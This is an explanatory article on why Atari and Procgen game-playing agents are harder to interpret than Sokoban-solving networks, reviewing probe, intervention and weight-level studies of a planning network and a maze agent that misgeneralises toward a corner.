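# Why Atari and Procgen agents have been harder to explain than puzzle-solving agents

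## The agents compared and what it means to explain an episode

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards or penalties, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Games are a common testing ground because they keep score and researchers can restart them as often as needed. Many game-playing agents are neural networks with a million or more numerical weights. Training sets these weights so that the agent plays well, but it doesn't produce a description of how the agent does so. Interpretability research tries to work out that description from the weights.

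Researchers have gone fairly far in explaining agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. They have partly traced how a network forms a plan for a level and carries it out to the last push. There is no comparable account for agents that play Atari 2600 console games or CoinRun, a platformer from a suite of computer-generated games called Procgen. For those agents, researchers have found recognisable features and mapped which parts of the screen matter. The difference is one of degree, since the Sokoban account has gaps and a partly explained agent that hunts for cheese in mazes is itself a Procgen agent working from pixels. The difference could come from the pixels, from information the screen leaves out, from chance events, from policies that merely react, or from the methods researchers happened to use.

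### An episode as a loop

An episode is one complete play of a game or level, from start to finish. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat play as a sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and the same picture fits every agent in the comparison. One turn of the loop has two halves:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, m_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

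At each step, the network's policy $\pi$ turns the current observation $o_t$ and any memory $m_{t-1}$ the network has kept into a probability for each available action, and one action $a_t$ results. The game's rules $p$ then take the current state $s_t$ and the action and return the next state, which determines the next observation.

Many agents also compute a value function, an estimate of the reward they will collect from the current state onward. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues outputs one such estimate for each possible action, and its policy is usually to take the action with the highest estimate. Recurrent memory consists of activations that a network carries from one step to the next. A network without it computes its output from the current observation alone.

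An explanation of a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from observation to action, can be true and still leave most of the episode unexplained. Suppose the explanation is that the agent jumped at step 40 because certain activations responded to an obstacle ahead. If the network has memory, the jump also depended partly on $m_{39}$, which earlier passes produced. The jump also changes what the agent observes at step 41, so the explanation doesn't extend to later actions unless it covers the observations that the jump leads to. This second problem remains even for a purely reactive policy, which picks each action from the current input alone. An explanation of such a policy covers a whole episode only if it holds for all the observations the agent will encounter.

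### Reading a network and changing it

The networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across an image-like grid. Each filter outputs a channel, a two-dimensional map of activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze agent in which one layer has 128 channels of 16×16 activations each, or 32,768 activations in all.

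A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen fact, such as where a box will go next, from a network's activations. An intervention is a change to activations or weights made to test what they cause. Attribution divides the credit for an output among the network's inputs or internal activations. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over the screen to show which regions mattered.

Probes should be paired with interventions, because a probe can succeed by picking up information that the network never uses. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to read off the next box. It had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 74%. But when they edited the activations to change the probe's answer, the agent's action changed to match in only about 5.5% of cases. The probe's score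 alone would have greatly overstated how much that information matters.

### Three tests for an explanation

An episode-level explanation describes a network's internals in a way that predicts and explains its actions across a whole episode. Three tests distinguish it from weaker explanations.

An explanation of an episode has to pass three tests. First, it has to predict the agent's later actions, not only the next one. Second, changing the parts it names has to change behaviour in the way it predicts. These two tests follow Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who call a plan "causally represented" if a simple model can extract the agent's future actions from its present activations, and editing those activations changes the future actions to match. Third, the explanation has to follow from the weights. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues,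 2025), an explanation built from measured effects on one input is valid for that input, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to all inputs.

The first test is too easy by itself. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the standard Atari emulator is fully deterministic, so an agent can score highly with an open-loop policy, a memorised list of actions that ignores the screen. If the agent adds no randomness of its own, a researcher could similarly record one episode and use the recording to "predict" every action in the replay. The recording explains nothing, because it has no part to change, so it fails the second test, and it contains no information about the weights.

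The second test is weaker if researchers edit an activation and check only the agent's next action, and stronger if they check the whole course of play. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the stronger version on Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route they had chosen for it.

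### How small errors add up

Long episodes are much harder to predict in full than short ones. Suppose an explanation predicts each action with 99% accuracy, and its errors are independent and can't be undone, so one miss ruins the rest of the prediction. The chance of predicting an entire episode of $n$ steps correctly is then $0.99^n$. For 20 steps that is 82%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%, or roughly one episode in 23,000. To reach 82% over 1,000 steps, the explanation would need to be 99.98% accurate at each step.

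Checking an explanation one step at a time, against situations the agent really reached, makes this problem easy to miss because a score of 99% stays at 99% however long the game lasts. The score collapses only when the explanation has to run forward without correction or must get every action right.

Both assumptions are harsh, though. Errors often cluster, so an explanation that goes wrong only around one kind of obstacle will fail badly, but only on levels that contain it. Many errors are also recoverable. If the predicted play takes five steps to line up with the real play again after a miss, the explanation is on track about 95% of the time in the long run, because about 100 good steps come before each miss. A longer episode does not lower this figure.

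How easily an agent can recover from an error depends on the game. In a maze it can walk back, but in CoinRun a collision kills it at once. In Sokoban the player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. But some Sokoban errors are recoverable. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing their agent towards an inferior plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. An explanation that misses a few moves may therefore still correctly predict where the boxes end up, and for many purposes that prediction is enough.

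### The four set-ups

The table compares the games as researchers usually set them up for these agents. "Randomness" means chance in how the game responds to an action. DQN (deep Q-network) is the Atari agent developed by Mnih and colleagues.

| Set-up | Input | Memory | Visible area | Randomness within an episode | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 8×8 grid of symbols, or 10×10 colour image with one pixel per tile | Recurrent | Whole board | None | Median solution 30 steps on training levels; limit about 120 |
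| Procgen Maze | 64×64 colour image | None | Whole maze | None | Varies with maze size; limit 500 |
| CoinRun | 64×64 colour image | None | Window centred on the agent | None in the Procgen version | 50 to 500 steps for an optimal agent; limit 1,000 |
| Atari (DQN) | 84×84 greyscale image, last four frames | Only the four frames | Whole screen, but not the console's internal state | None originally; optional "sticky actions" since 2017 | Until game over; varies by game and skill |

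Bush and colleagues gave their Sokoban network a symbolic board in which each square is in one of seven states, while Taufeeque and colleagues gave theirs a tiny image. The second agent plays from pixels, but it receives only 300 numbers at each step, compared with 12,288 in CoinRun and 28,224 in Atari. In both Sokoban networks the channels also keep the shape of the board, so each activation corresponds to one square. In the maze agent, the researchers had to stretch a 16×16 map over a 25×25 game grid to match each activation to a place. The networks are closer in size, with 1.29 million weights in the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues and 3.5 million in the maze agent.

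The main source on Procgen is *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues. They designed the games to need very little memory, and found that agents with and without recurrence did about equally well. In Maze, the agent sees the whole maze except in a special "memory" mode, which restricts the view to a patch around it. Even in a full view, some objects may not be visible. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the cheese with other objects and noticed that shrinking the picture to 64×64 made a line-shaped goal vanish about half the time. The time limit is also a poor guide to how long an episode usually lasts. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified 5×5 mazes, a trained agent needed four steps on average and a random one 96.

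The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied was trained on an altered version of the game. Standard Maze puts the cheese at a random spot. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the agent, kept the cheese in or near the top-right corner during training to see whether the agent would learn to seek the cheese or the corner.

CoinRun is older than the rest of Procgen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with a view that follows the agent and hides everything beyond the edge of the window. A single frame also doesn't show the agent's speed, which a player needs to time a jump, so the original version paints the agent's velocity into a corner of the image as two small squares. The Procgen version drops the squares, which makes the game considerably harder.

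Atari's entry for length is the vaguest because there is no typical figure. Episode length differs from game to game, and Machado and colleagues note that in many games better agents play longer episodes. Researchers also define the end of an episode differently, some ending it when the player loses a life and others when the game is over. The console shows 60 frames a second and agents commonly choose an action every fourth frame, which makes 900 decisions in a minute of play. An explanation that is 99% accurate at each step and cannot recover from an error would stay correct for the whole minute about once in 8,000 tries.

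### Chance between levels and chance within them

Randomness can enter these games when a level is generated or during play. Procgen generates its levels at random, so the walls, platforms and enemies differ from one episode to the next. Once a level exists, though, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and Cobbe and colleagues state that this holds for all 16 games. Sokoban's 900,000 training levels also come from a generator, and nothing random happens once play begins. Each Atari game starts from the same state every time, so any randomness has to come in during play.

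Randomness in Atari usually comes from sticky actions. As *Dopamine* (2018) defines them, the game repeats the agent's previous action, with a set probability, instead of taking the one the agent just chose. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses the usual recommended probability of 0.25. At that setting, the chance of 20 steps without a forced repeat is only about 0.3%, though a repeat has no effect when the agent had chosen the same action anyway.

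The policy can also be a source of chance. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent sampled its actions from its probabilities during training, but after training it always takes the most probable action. An agent that keeps sampling can play the same deterministic level differently on every attempt.

When levels are random, an explanation must hold on layouts that nobody examined while building it. Random events within a level add another difficulty, because even someone with a complete account of the network can predict only a range of possible episodes. These events also make interventions harder to interpret. In a deterministic game with a greedy agent, a researcher can replay a level with one activation changed and attribute any difference in play to that change. With sticky actions, two runs can diverge even when nothing has been changed, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison many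 times.

A game can also be deterministic and still look random on screen. In Chaser, a Procgen game modelled on Ms. Pac-Man, the number used to generate the level also determines the enemies' moves, but it never appears in the image. A researcher with access to the simulator can replay those moves exactly, while the agent has to play as though they were random.

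## The plan inside the Sokoban network

Sokoban hides nothing of this kind, so an agent could work out a whole solution before its first move. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that behaves somewhat as if it does this. It plays Sokoban well, and it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before starting. Nobody had built planning into it. Its training was model-free, meaning that it learned from observations and rewards, without a simulator for trying out moves or a search procedure. Its behaviour alone couldn't show whether it formed plans or had just learned very good reflexes, so two groups of researchers examined its internal workings.

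### The network

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with learned gates that control how much old memory it keeps and how much new information it lets in. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory in a grid and computes the gates with convolutions. Both groups studied DRC(3,3), which has three such layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. This gives the network nine layers of computation between an observation and an action. The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, and the activations carry over from one move to the next.

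The three layers have 32 board-shaped channels each, or 96 in all. Their filters, also called kernels, are 3×3, so one convolution can move information by only one square. The network can spread some information faster by taking the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeding them back in, but a detailed path across the board has to grow square by square.

For one layer, the update is

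$$c = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two maps square by square. The layer computes the four gates $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$ from the encoded board, from the layer before it and from its own previous output. It keeps two sets of maps, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$. Bush and colleagues looked for plans in $c$, while Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with $h$.

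The two groups trained their networks separately. The network Bush and colleagues studied learned from 250 million moves on a symbolic board and solves 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. The other learned from 2 billion moves on tiny images and solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. Forcing it to stand still for six steps, which the researchers call thinking steps, raises its success rate to 81.3% on medium levels and 49.7% on hard ones.

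### Finding the plan with probes

Bush and colleagues expected the network to plan in terms of single squares, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends mainly on its neighbours. They chose two facts to look for at each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The board doesn't show these facts, since they depend on what the agent does later.

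The smallest probes read only the 32 activations at one square and have 160 weights. For box pushes, the probe on the best layer had an F1 score of 0.93, averaged over the five possible answers. A probe given the same square of the raw observation scored 0.25, but this is a weak baseline because a single square of the board contains almost no information about the future. With a 3×3 patch, which is a fairer baseline, the observation probe scored 0.52. The network probe gained much less from the larger patch, reaching 0.95, so the network evidently stores information about a square's future at that square. For the agent's own steps, the single-square probes scored 0.86 on the network's activations and 0.23 on the observation.

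Bush and colleagues also tried to use probes to read off the action the agent would take one to ten steps ahead. These probes took all the cell-state activations of a layer as input and had 10,240 weights, yet they did only a little better than probes on the raw observation. The plan is therefore more like a board with arrows drawn on it than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". An arrow gives the direction in which a box will leave a square, but not when.

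Bush and colleagues read the probes at every tick and watched the arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, the first arrows led down a corridor that the box itself would have blocked, and a few ticks later a longer, workable route replaced them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of an episode, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. These are selected examples on handmade levels, so they show that the network can plan this way but not how often it does.

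A test with corridors gives firmer evidence. Each corridor has a box beside a target at its mouth and another box at its far end. The obvious first move, pushing the near box onto the target, seals off the far box and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without any thinking steps, but needed three thinking steps to do the same with a 14-square corridor. This is what one would expect if information about the far box has to travel back along the corridor before the agent chooses its move.

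To test interventions, Bush and colleagues then made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. In each level, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The agent then took the longer walk and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. For the longer push, the rates in the three layers were 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size, used for comparison, gave erratic results. For the longer walk, they succeeded about 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. The contrast is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors succeeded only 4.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the probe's vectors.

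An edit that forces an agent into a worse route might simply be damaging the network. Bush and colleagues therefore also made 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed, and added the arrow it needed, such as one for the agent stepping into the corridor. At the right strength, the edit let the agent solve levels that it had previously needed thinking steps to solve. It is hard to see how damage could do that, so the edit seems to supply a piece of the plan that the network had not formed in time.

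Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran similar probes on a standard set of hard levels. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations it read produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted as a success. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count. These lower rates aren't directly comparable with the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues achieved, because Bush and colleagues edited a whole route in levels built around a choice of where to walk, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time in levels where the boxes mostly determine where the agent has to go.

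The 2024 study also explained why the agent often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, which lowers its reward. Its plan is worse than usual at these moments. On hard levels, the box probe had an F1 score of 51% where a circle began, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. Forcing six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles on medium levels. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network extra ticks to finish its plan, though somebody watching only the screen would probably take it for a mistake.

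### From probes to single channels

A probe mixes many activations together, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also looked for cleaner features with sparse autoencoders, a popular method for networks that blend several concepts in the same activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

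Autoencoders were unnecessary on the Sokoban network. They found features for targets and for the agent's next move, but every feature that the researchers could interpret already existed as a single channel. For targets, the best channel had an F1 score of 97.8%, and the best autoencoder feature scored 98.0%. For the next move, the autoencoder features scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average than the channels.

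Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) labelled all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand. The last column of the table shows how often editing a group of channels changed the agent's next action as intended.

| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square stands for | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
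| Combined path | 29 | Movement in two or more directions | Not given |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | Not given |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | Not given |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which hold the plan. Some of their maps are shifted a square or two from the true position, and some channels use negative values where others use positive ones. Once the researchers had corrected for these differences, they could read the channels without a probe.

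To check the labels, the researchers erased what channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute them from the observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

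The other 37 channels also matter, since they include the eight next-action channels, which control almost every move. The experiment erases only a channel's memory, and a next-action channel can work without memory because the network can refill it each time from the path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the edits in the table on 10,000 moves and counted a success if they could force any alternative action. The scores near 100% are weak evidence about planning because they belong to channels just before the output, where an edit is close to changing the action directly. The 86.3% for box movement is more interesting, but it is only slightly above the 82.5% that the 2024 box probe reached, and the margins of error overlap. For boxes, the channels mainly offer a simpler description. The score for the agent's own movement improved more, from 20.7% to 53.2%. That is still modest because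 these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

### How a path grows

The simpler description can also help explain the weights, because if each channel has a plain meaning, the weights that connect two channels can have one too.

A path begins with the encoder, the part of the network that first processes the image. The encoder is linear, so the researchers could multiply its weights by those of the layer that takes its output to get a single 9×9 kernel that maps screen colours to each gate. In a box-right channel, this kernel activates a few squares to the right of a box and a few squares to the left of a target, so the plan starts as short segments of path at both ends.

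Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the stubs. If a box-right channel is active at a square, a forward kernel adds activation at the next square to the right, where the push would move the box. A backward kernel adds activation at the square to the left, because a box pushed right from there would arrive at the active square. Turn kernels extend paths from one channel to another, so a path that has been going down can continue to the right.

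If one leaves out the gates, the duplicate channels and the other two directions, an update to the box-right channel at a square $s$ looks roughly like this:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s) \approx a\,[R(s_{\text{left}}) + R(s_{\text{right}})] + b\,[D(s_{\text{above}}) + D(s_{\text{right}})] + k\,R(s) - w\,D(s) + E(s)$$

$R$ and $D$ are the strengths of the box-right and box-down channels, and $s_{\text{left}}$ is the square to the left of $s$. The terms with $a$ extend straight paths forward and backward, and the terms with $b$ add turns. Because $a$ is larger than $b$, a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. The terms with $k$ and $w$ make the two directions compete for the same square. $E$ is the board's contribution, which is positive where a path should start and negative where it has to stop.

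Without the negative part of $E$, the kernels would extend paths through walls and past targets. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by subtracting activation at those squares. Together, the extension kernels and this subtraction form a partial model of the game's rules, representing where a push takes a box and which pushes are impossible.

Negative activation can also undo a path. The extension kernels spread it the same way they spread positive activation, so a wall at the end of a path can weaken the squares that led there. In an example that Taufeeque and colleagues traced on a 20×20 board, a path growing backward from the target reaches a fork and continues straight, since straight extension is stronger. It meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall. Negative activation then spreads back towards the fork, the first branch weakens, and the other branch grows until it joins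 the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the final wall to be positive, the path continued through the wall and the network did not find the correct route.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this intervention across 512 levels, at moments when a planned square next to a negative one lost more than half its activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which mostly represent moves 10 to 50 steps away, but in only 48.9% for short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps. They suggest the short-term figure is low because negative values in those channels have other uses too, including the competition between directions. That is plausible, but they did not filter out those cases to check.

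### One box with two equal routes

The competition is easiest to follow in a level built to show it. A box has to move down and to the right to reach its target, and going down first is as good as going right first.

By the second tick, the encoder has started both routes, and the box-down and box-right channels are about equally strong on the box's square. Over the next two moves, straight kernels lengthen each route from both ends, turn kernels take it around the corner, and negative signals stop it at the target. Meanwhile, the two channels inhibit each other on the box's square. The box-down channel reinforces itself slightly more than the box-right channel does, so its small lead grows. By the last tick of the second move, the box-down channel dominates, and the route that starts by going right fades.

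Taufeeque and colleagues then set the kernels between the two channels to zero, and both routes stayed active, so inhibition between the channels normally selects the route. Nothing about the level favours going down first, and only a slight imbalance in the weights breaks the tie that way.

This result changes an earlier conclusion. In 2024 the group found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search by generating plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. On the two-route level, however, the network does hold two competing plans. It is less clear whether it evaluates them in the ordinary sense, because the strength of a path does not measure its length, and short routes usually win because they connect sooner.

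The researchers tested that idea by setting the network's initial activations so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route were already partly complete. When each route had two squares left, the network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. So the choice is something like a race between routes, some of which are eliminated by walls. It still fits a definition of planning that requires the agent to form possible actions, evaluate their consequences and act on the result, but the evaluation is crude.

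### From the plan to the next move

Agent-movement channels plan where the agent walks. They copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. They also extend separate paths from the agent to the box, using similar kernels.

The grid next-action channels then isolate the one move that starts from the agent's current square. The network spreads this signal across the whole board, and the final layers turn it into an action. By the next observation, the agent and perhaps a box have moved. The encoder's response to their new positions cancels the part of the path they have just covered, and the rest of the plan carries over. Because of this cycle, describing the mechanism comes close to explaining a whole episode rather than a single decision.

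Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with its long-term channels, which are exempt from the competition, so one of them can hold the later push while a short-term channel holds the earlier one. The active short-term channel blocks the competing one through the $j$ gate. After the first push, the active channel's activation disappears, the block ends, and the later push moves into the short-term channel for its direction.

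### Larger boards and other networks

If the account is right, it should help researchers repair the network where it fails. The network trained only on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) reasoned that stronger extension kernels would keep long paths from fading, so they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state. The network could then solve a 40×40 level it had previously failed. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

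On larger boards, though, a small probe has to choose the actions, because the network's final layers accept only 10×10 boards. The paper's main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but in an appendix the 40×40 level is solved at 1.2, and in an example at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop. The lower value seems safer. Either way, the repair works only over a limited range, because paths still fade on much larger boards and a larger multiplier makes the planning unstable.

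To check that the account held for more than one network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. They found short- and long-term path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and a similar pattern of competition between directions. By this method, the five networks, including the original, had on average about 27 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels. The automatic labels are rough, with an F1 score of 73.7% against hand-made labels for the box and agent channels. The researchers also don't report repeating the first network's erasures and edits on the extra networks. The results are therefore good evidence that training tends to produce the same parts, but weaker evidence that those parts always function the same way.

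*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a follow-up study, compares architectures for Sokoban agents that use roughly equal computation per step. The best agent with memory used four layers and collected more reward than the best agent without memory, which used eight. That fits the idea that a network can build a plan over several moves instead of all at once. A network can have a plan without memory, though. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe on a deeper network with no memory and got an F1 score of 84.5%. That network has to recompute its plan at every step.

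Another paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), looks for planning in language models and distinguishes the Sokoban results as coming from networks "trained for planning". This is only loosely true. The training rewarded solving levels and never specified a plan, but an agent without foresight soon gets stuck in Sokoban.

### How the account does on the three tests

An explanation of an episode has to predict later actions. This one predicts the boxes' routes very well, and often how a level will look at the end. It is much weaker on the order of events, so it does not give the complete list of actions. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and comes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) say they cannot explain how or when it switches between boxes. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent puts a box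 on a target, takes it off to make room for another box, and repeats this indefinitely, which the arrows alone would not predict.

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Bush and colleagues changed how the agent solved entire levels. Taufeeque and colleagues mostly checked the next action, but they also used their understanding of the kernels to make the network prefer a longer route and to extend its reach on large boards. The last two results are particularly convincing because the researchers had to predict them from the mechanism.

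The explanation should also follow from the weights, but they match it less neatly than the formula suggests. The clean extension patterns are averages over many kernels. Most individual kernels do not match the ideal pattern, although Taufeeque and colleagues say that these mostly contain the same pattern shifted or with an extra square or two. A stricter test would replace every kernel with its idealised version and measure how many levels the network still solved. The analysis also largely ignores the memory in the cell state, on the grounds that most levels do not need it, but replacing that memory with its average value lowers performance by 21%.

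Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these as "not very useful", but their evidence is weak. Erasing the memory of all 37 non-path channels lowered the solve rate by 10.5%, and nobody knows how much of that drop came from the unlabelled ones. The labelled channels also carry information that their labels don't describe. When the researchers predicted activations from the positions of objects and the future moves of the agent and boxes, the average correlation was 66% for box-movement channels and 51% for agent-movement channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because a linear prediction misses things such as rejected plans.

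Some of the network's choices remain unexplained too. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network follows for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues accurately write that they "partially reverse-engineer" the network. They also warn that a network with another architecture, or one trained on another game, might learn a quite different algorithm.

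## The partly explained maze agent

Mini and colleagues studied the maze agent in 2023, before the Sokoban results. They knew of no earlier work that had located a goal inside a trained policy network of realistic size. The Sokoban networks might have been easier to explain because they have a memory in which a plan can persist and an input with one pixel or symbol per square, both of which the maze agent lacks.

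### What the agent does when the cheese moves

The network has 15 convolutional layers and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it, sometimes goes past it to the top right, and occasionally settles in another part of the maze. (CoinRun agents trained with the coin always in the same place also tend to run past it when it is elsewhere.) During training, the cheese could be on any open square in the top-right area, so walking to the corner would not have been enough to reach it every time. The network must therefore respond to the cheese itself, at least near the corner.

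These mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training area. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting success would be correct 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was correct for 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it. The distances are the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line between those two points. The longer each distance is, the less likely the agent is to reach the cheese.

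That removes about two fifths of the errors but still gets more than one maze in six wrong. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two lowers it by less than a percentage point. In one maze, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

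The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most surprising of the three, since the agent can't walk through walls and only the number of steps affects its reward. Mini and colleagues took its effect as a sign that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The straight-line and walking distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the straight-line distance didn't help in some of the regressions.

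### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers looked at the channels of a layer about halfway through the network to find out how it represents the cheese. They moved the cheese around in a maze editor and watched the activations change. Channel 55 was positive around the cheese and negative nearly everywhere else, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. They identified eleven channels by eye that followed the cheese this way.

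A channel that follows the cheese could also carry other information, such as where the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the eleven channels into its run on the first maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however much the walls differ.

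Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with something else that has a weaker effect. The effect of location is stronger than the 40% suggests, because the action shouldn't change when the two cheese locations are in the same direction from the decision square, as they often are.

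Another version of the test came out less well. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was in a random place. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Mini and colleagues admit that this result is weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely right. They suggest that the average hides large changes at a few important squares, and that they may have picked channels with unusually strong effects. Both explanations are reasonable, but the channels must still carry a fair amount of information unrelated to the cheese.

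### Moving the target with one number

If a positive activation in channel 55 marks the cheese's location, creating one artificially should draw the agent to a place with no cheese. The researchers tested this by setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 and leaving the rest of the network alone. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues used what they call the normalised path probability. For a square $s_n$ that is $n$ steps from the start, it is

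$$P_{\text{path}}(s_n) = \left(\prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ are the moves along the shortest route. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so a long route doesn't score lower just because it is long. On 13×13 mazes with the real cheese removed, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

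These figures are closer to the probability of getting a single step right than to success rates. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.647 has only a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step route without a mistake, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6%. It can still reach the target by pausing or turning back after a wrong move, but the measure doesn't count that. Mini and colleagues guessed, without calculating it, that the actual success rate in the largest mazes was about 50% for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right.

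The edit works best near the route from the agent's starting point in the bottom left to the top-right corner. Farther away, it still raises the chance that the agent reaches a square, but that chance is lower to begin with. Moving the real cheese to a square works better than any of the edits, so the network must also register the cheese in ways the eleven channels don't capture.

Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze, so the channels aren't interchangeable. Mini and colleagues said they did not yet deeply understand how the later layers use any of them.

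This gap led to a dispute about what the channels are. The researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, and a commenter replied that it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. One of the researchers answered that different channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of the location would not do. But the retargeting results fit both descriptions. Settling the dispute would require following the signal from these channels to the action.

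### Steering with whole patterns of activation

The researchers could also steer the agent without knowing which channels mattered. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector, in this case a "cheese vector". They computed it once, with the agent on its starting square, and subtracted it from the network's activations at every step of the episode.

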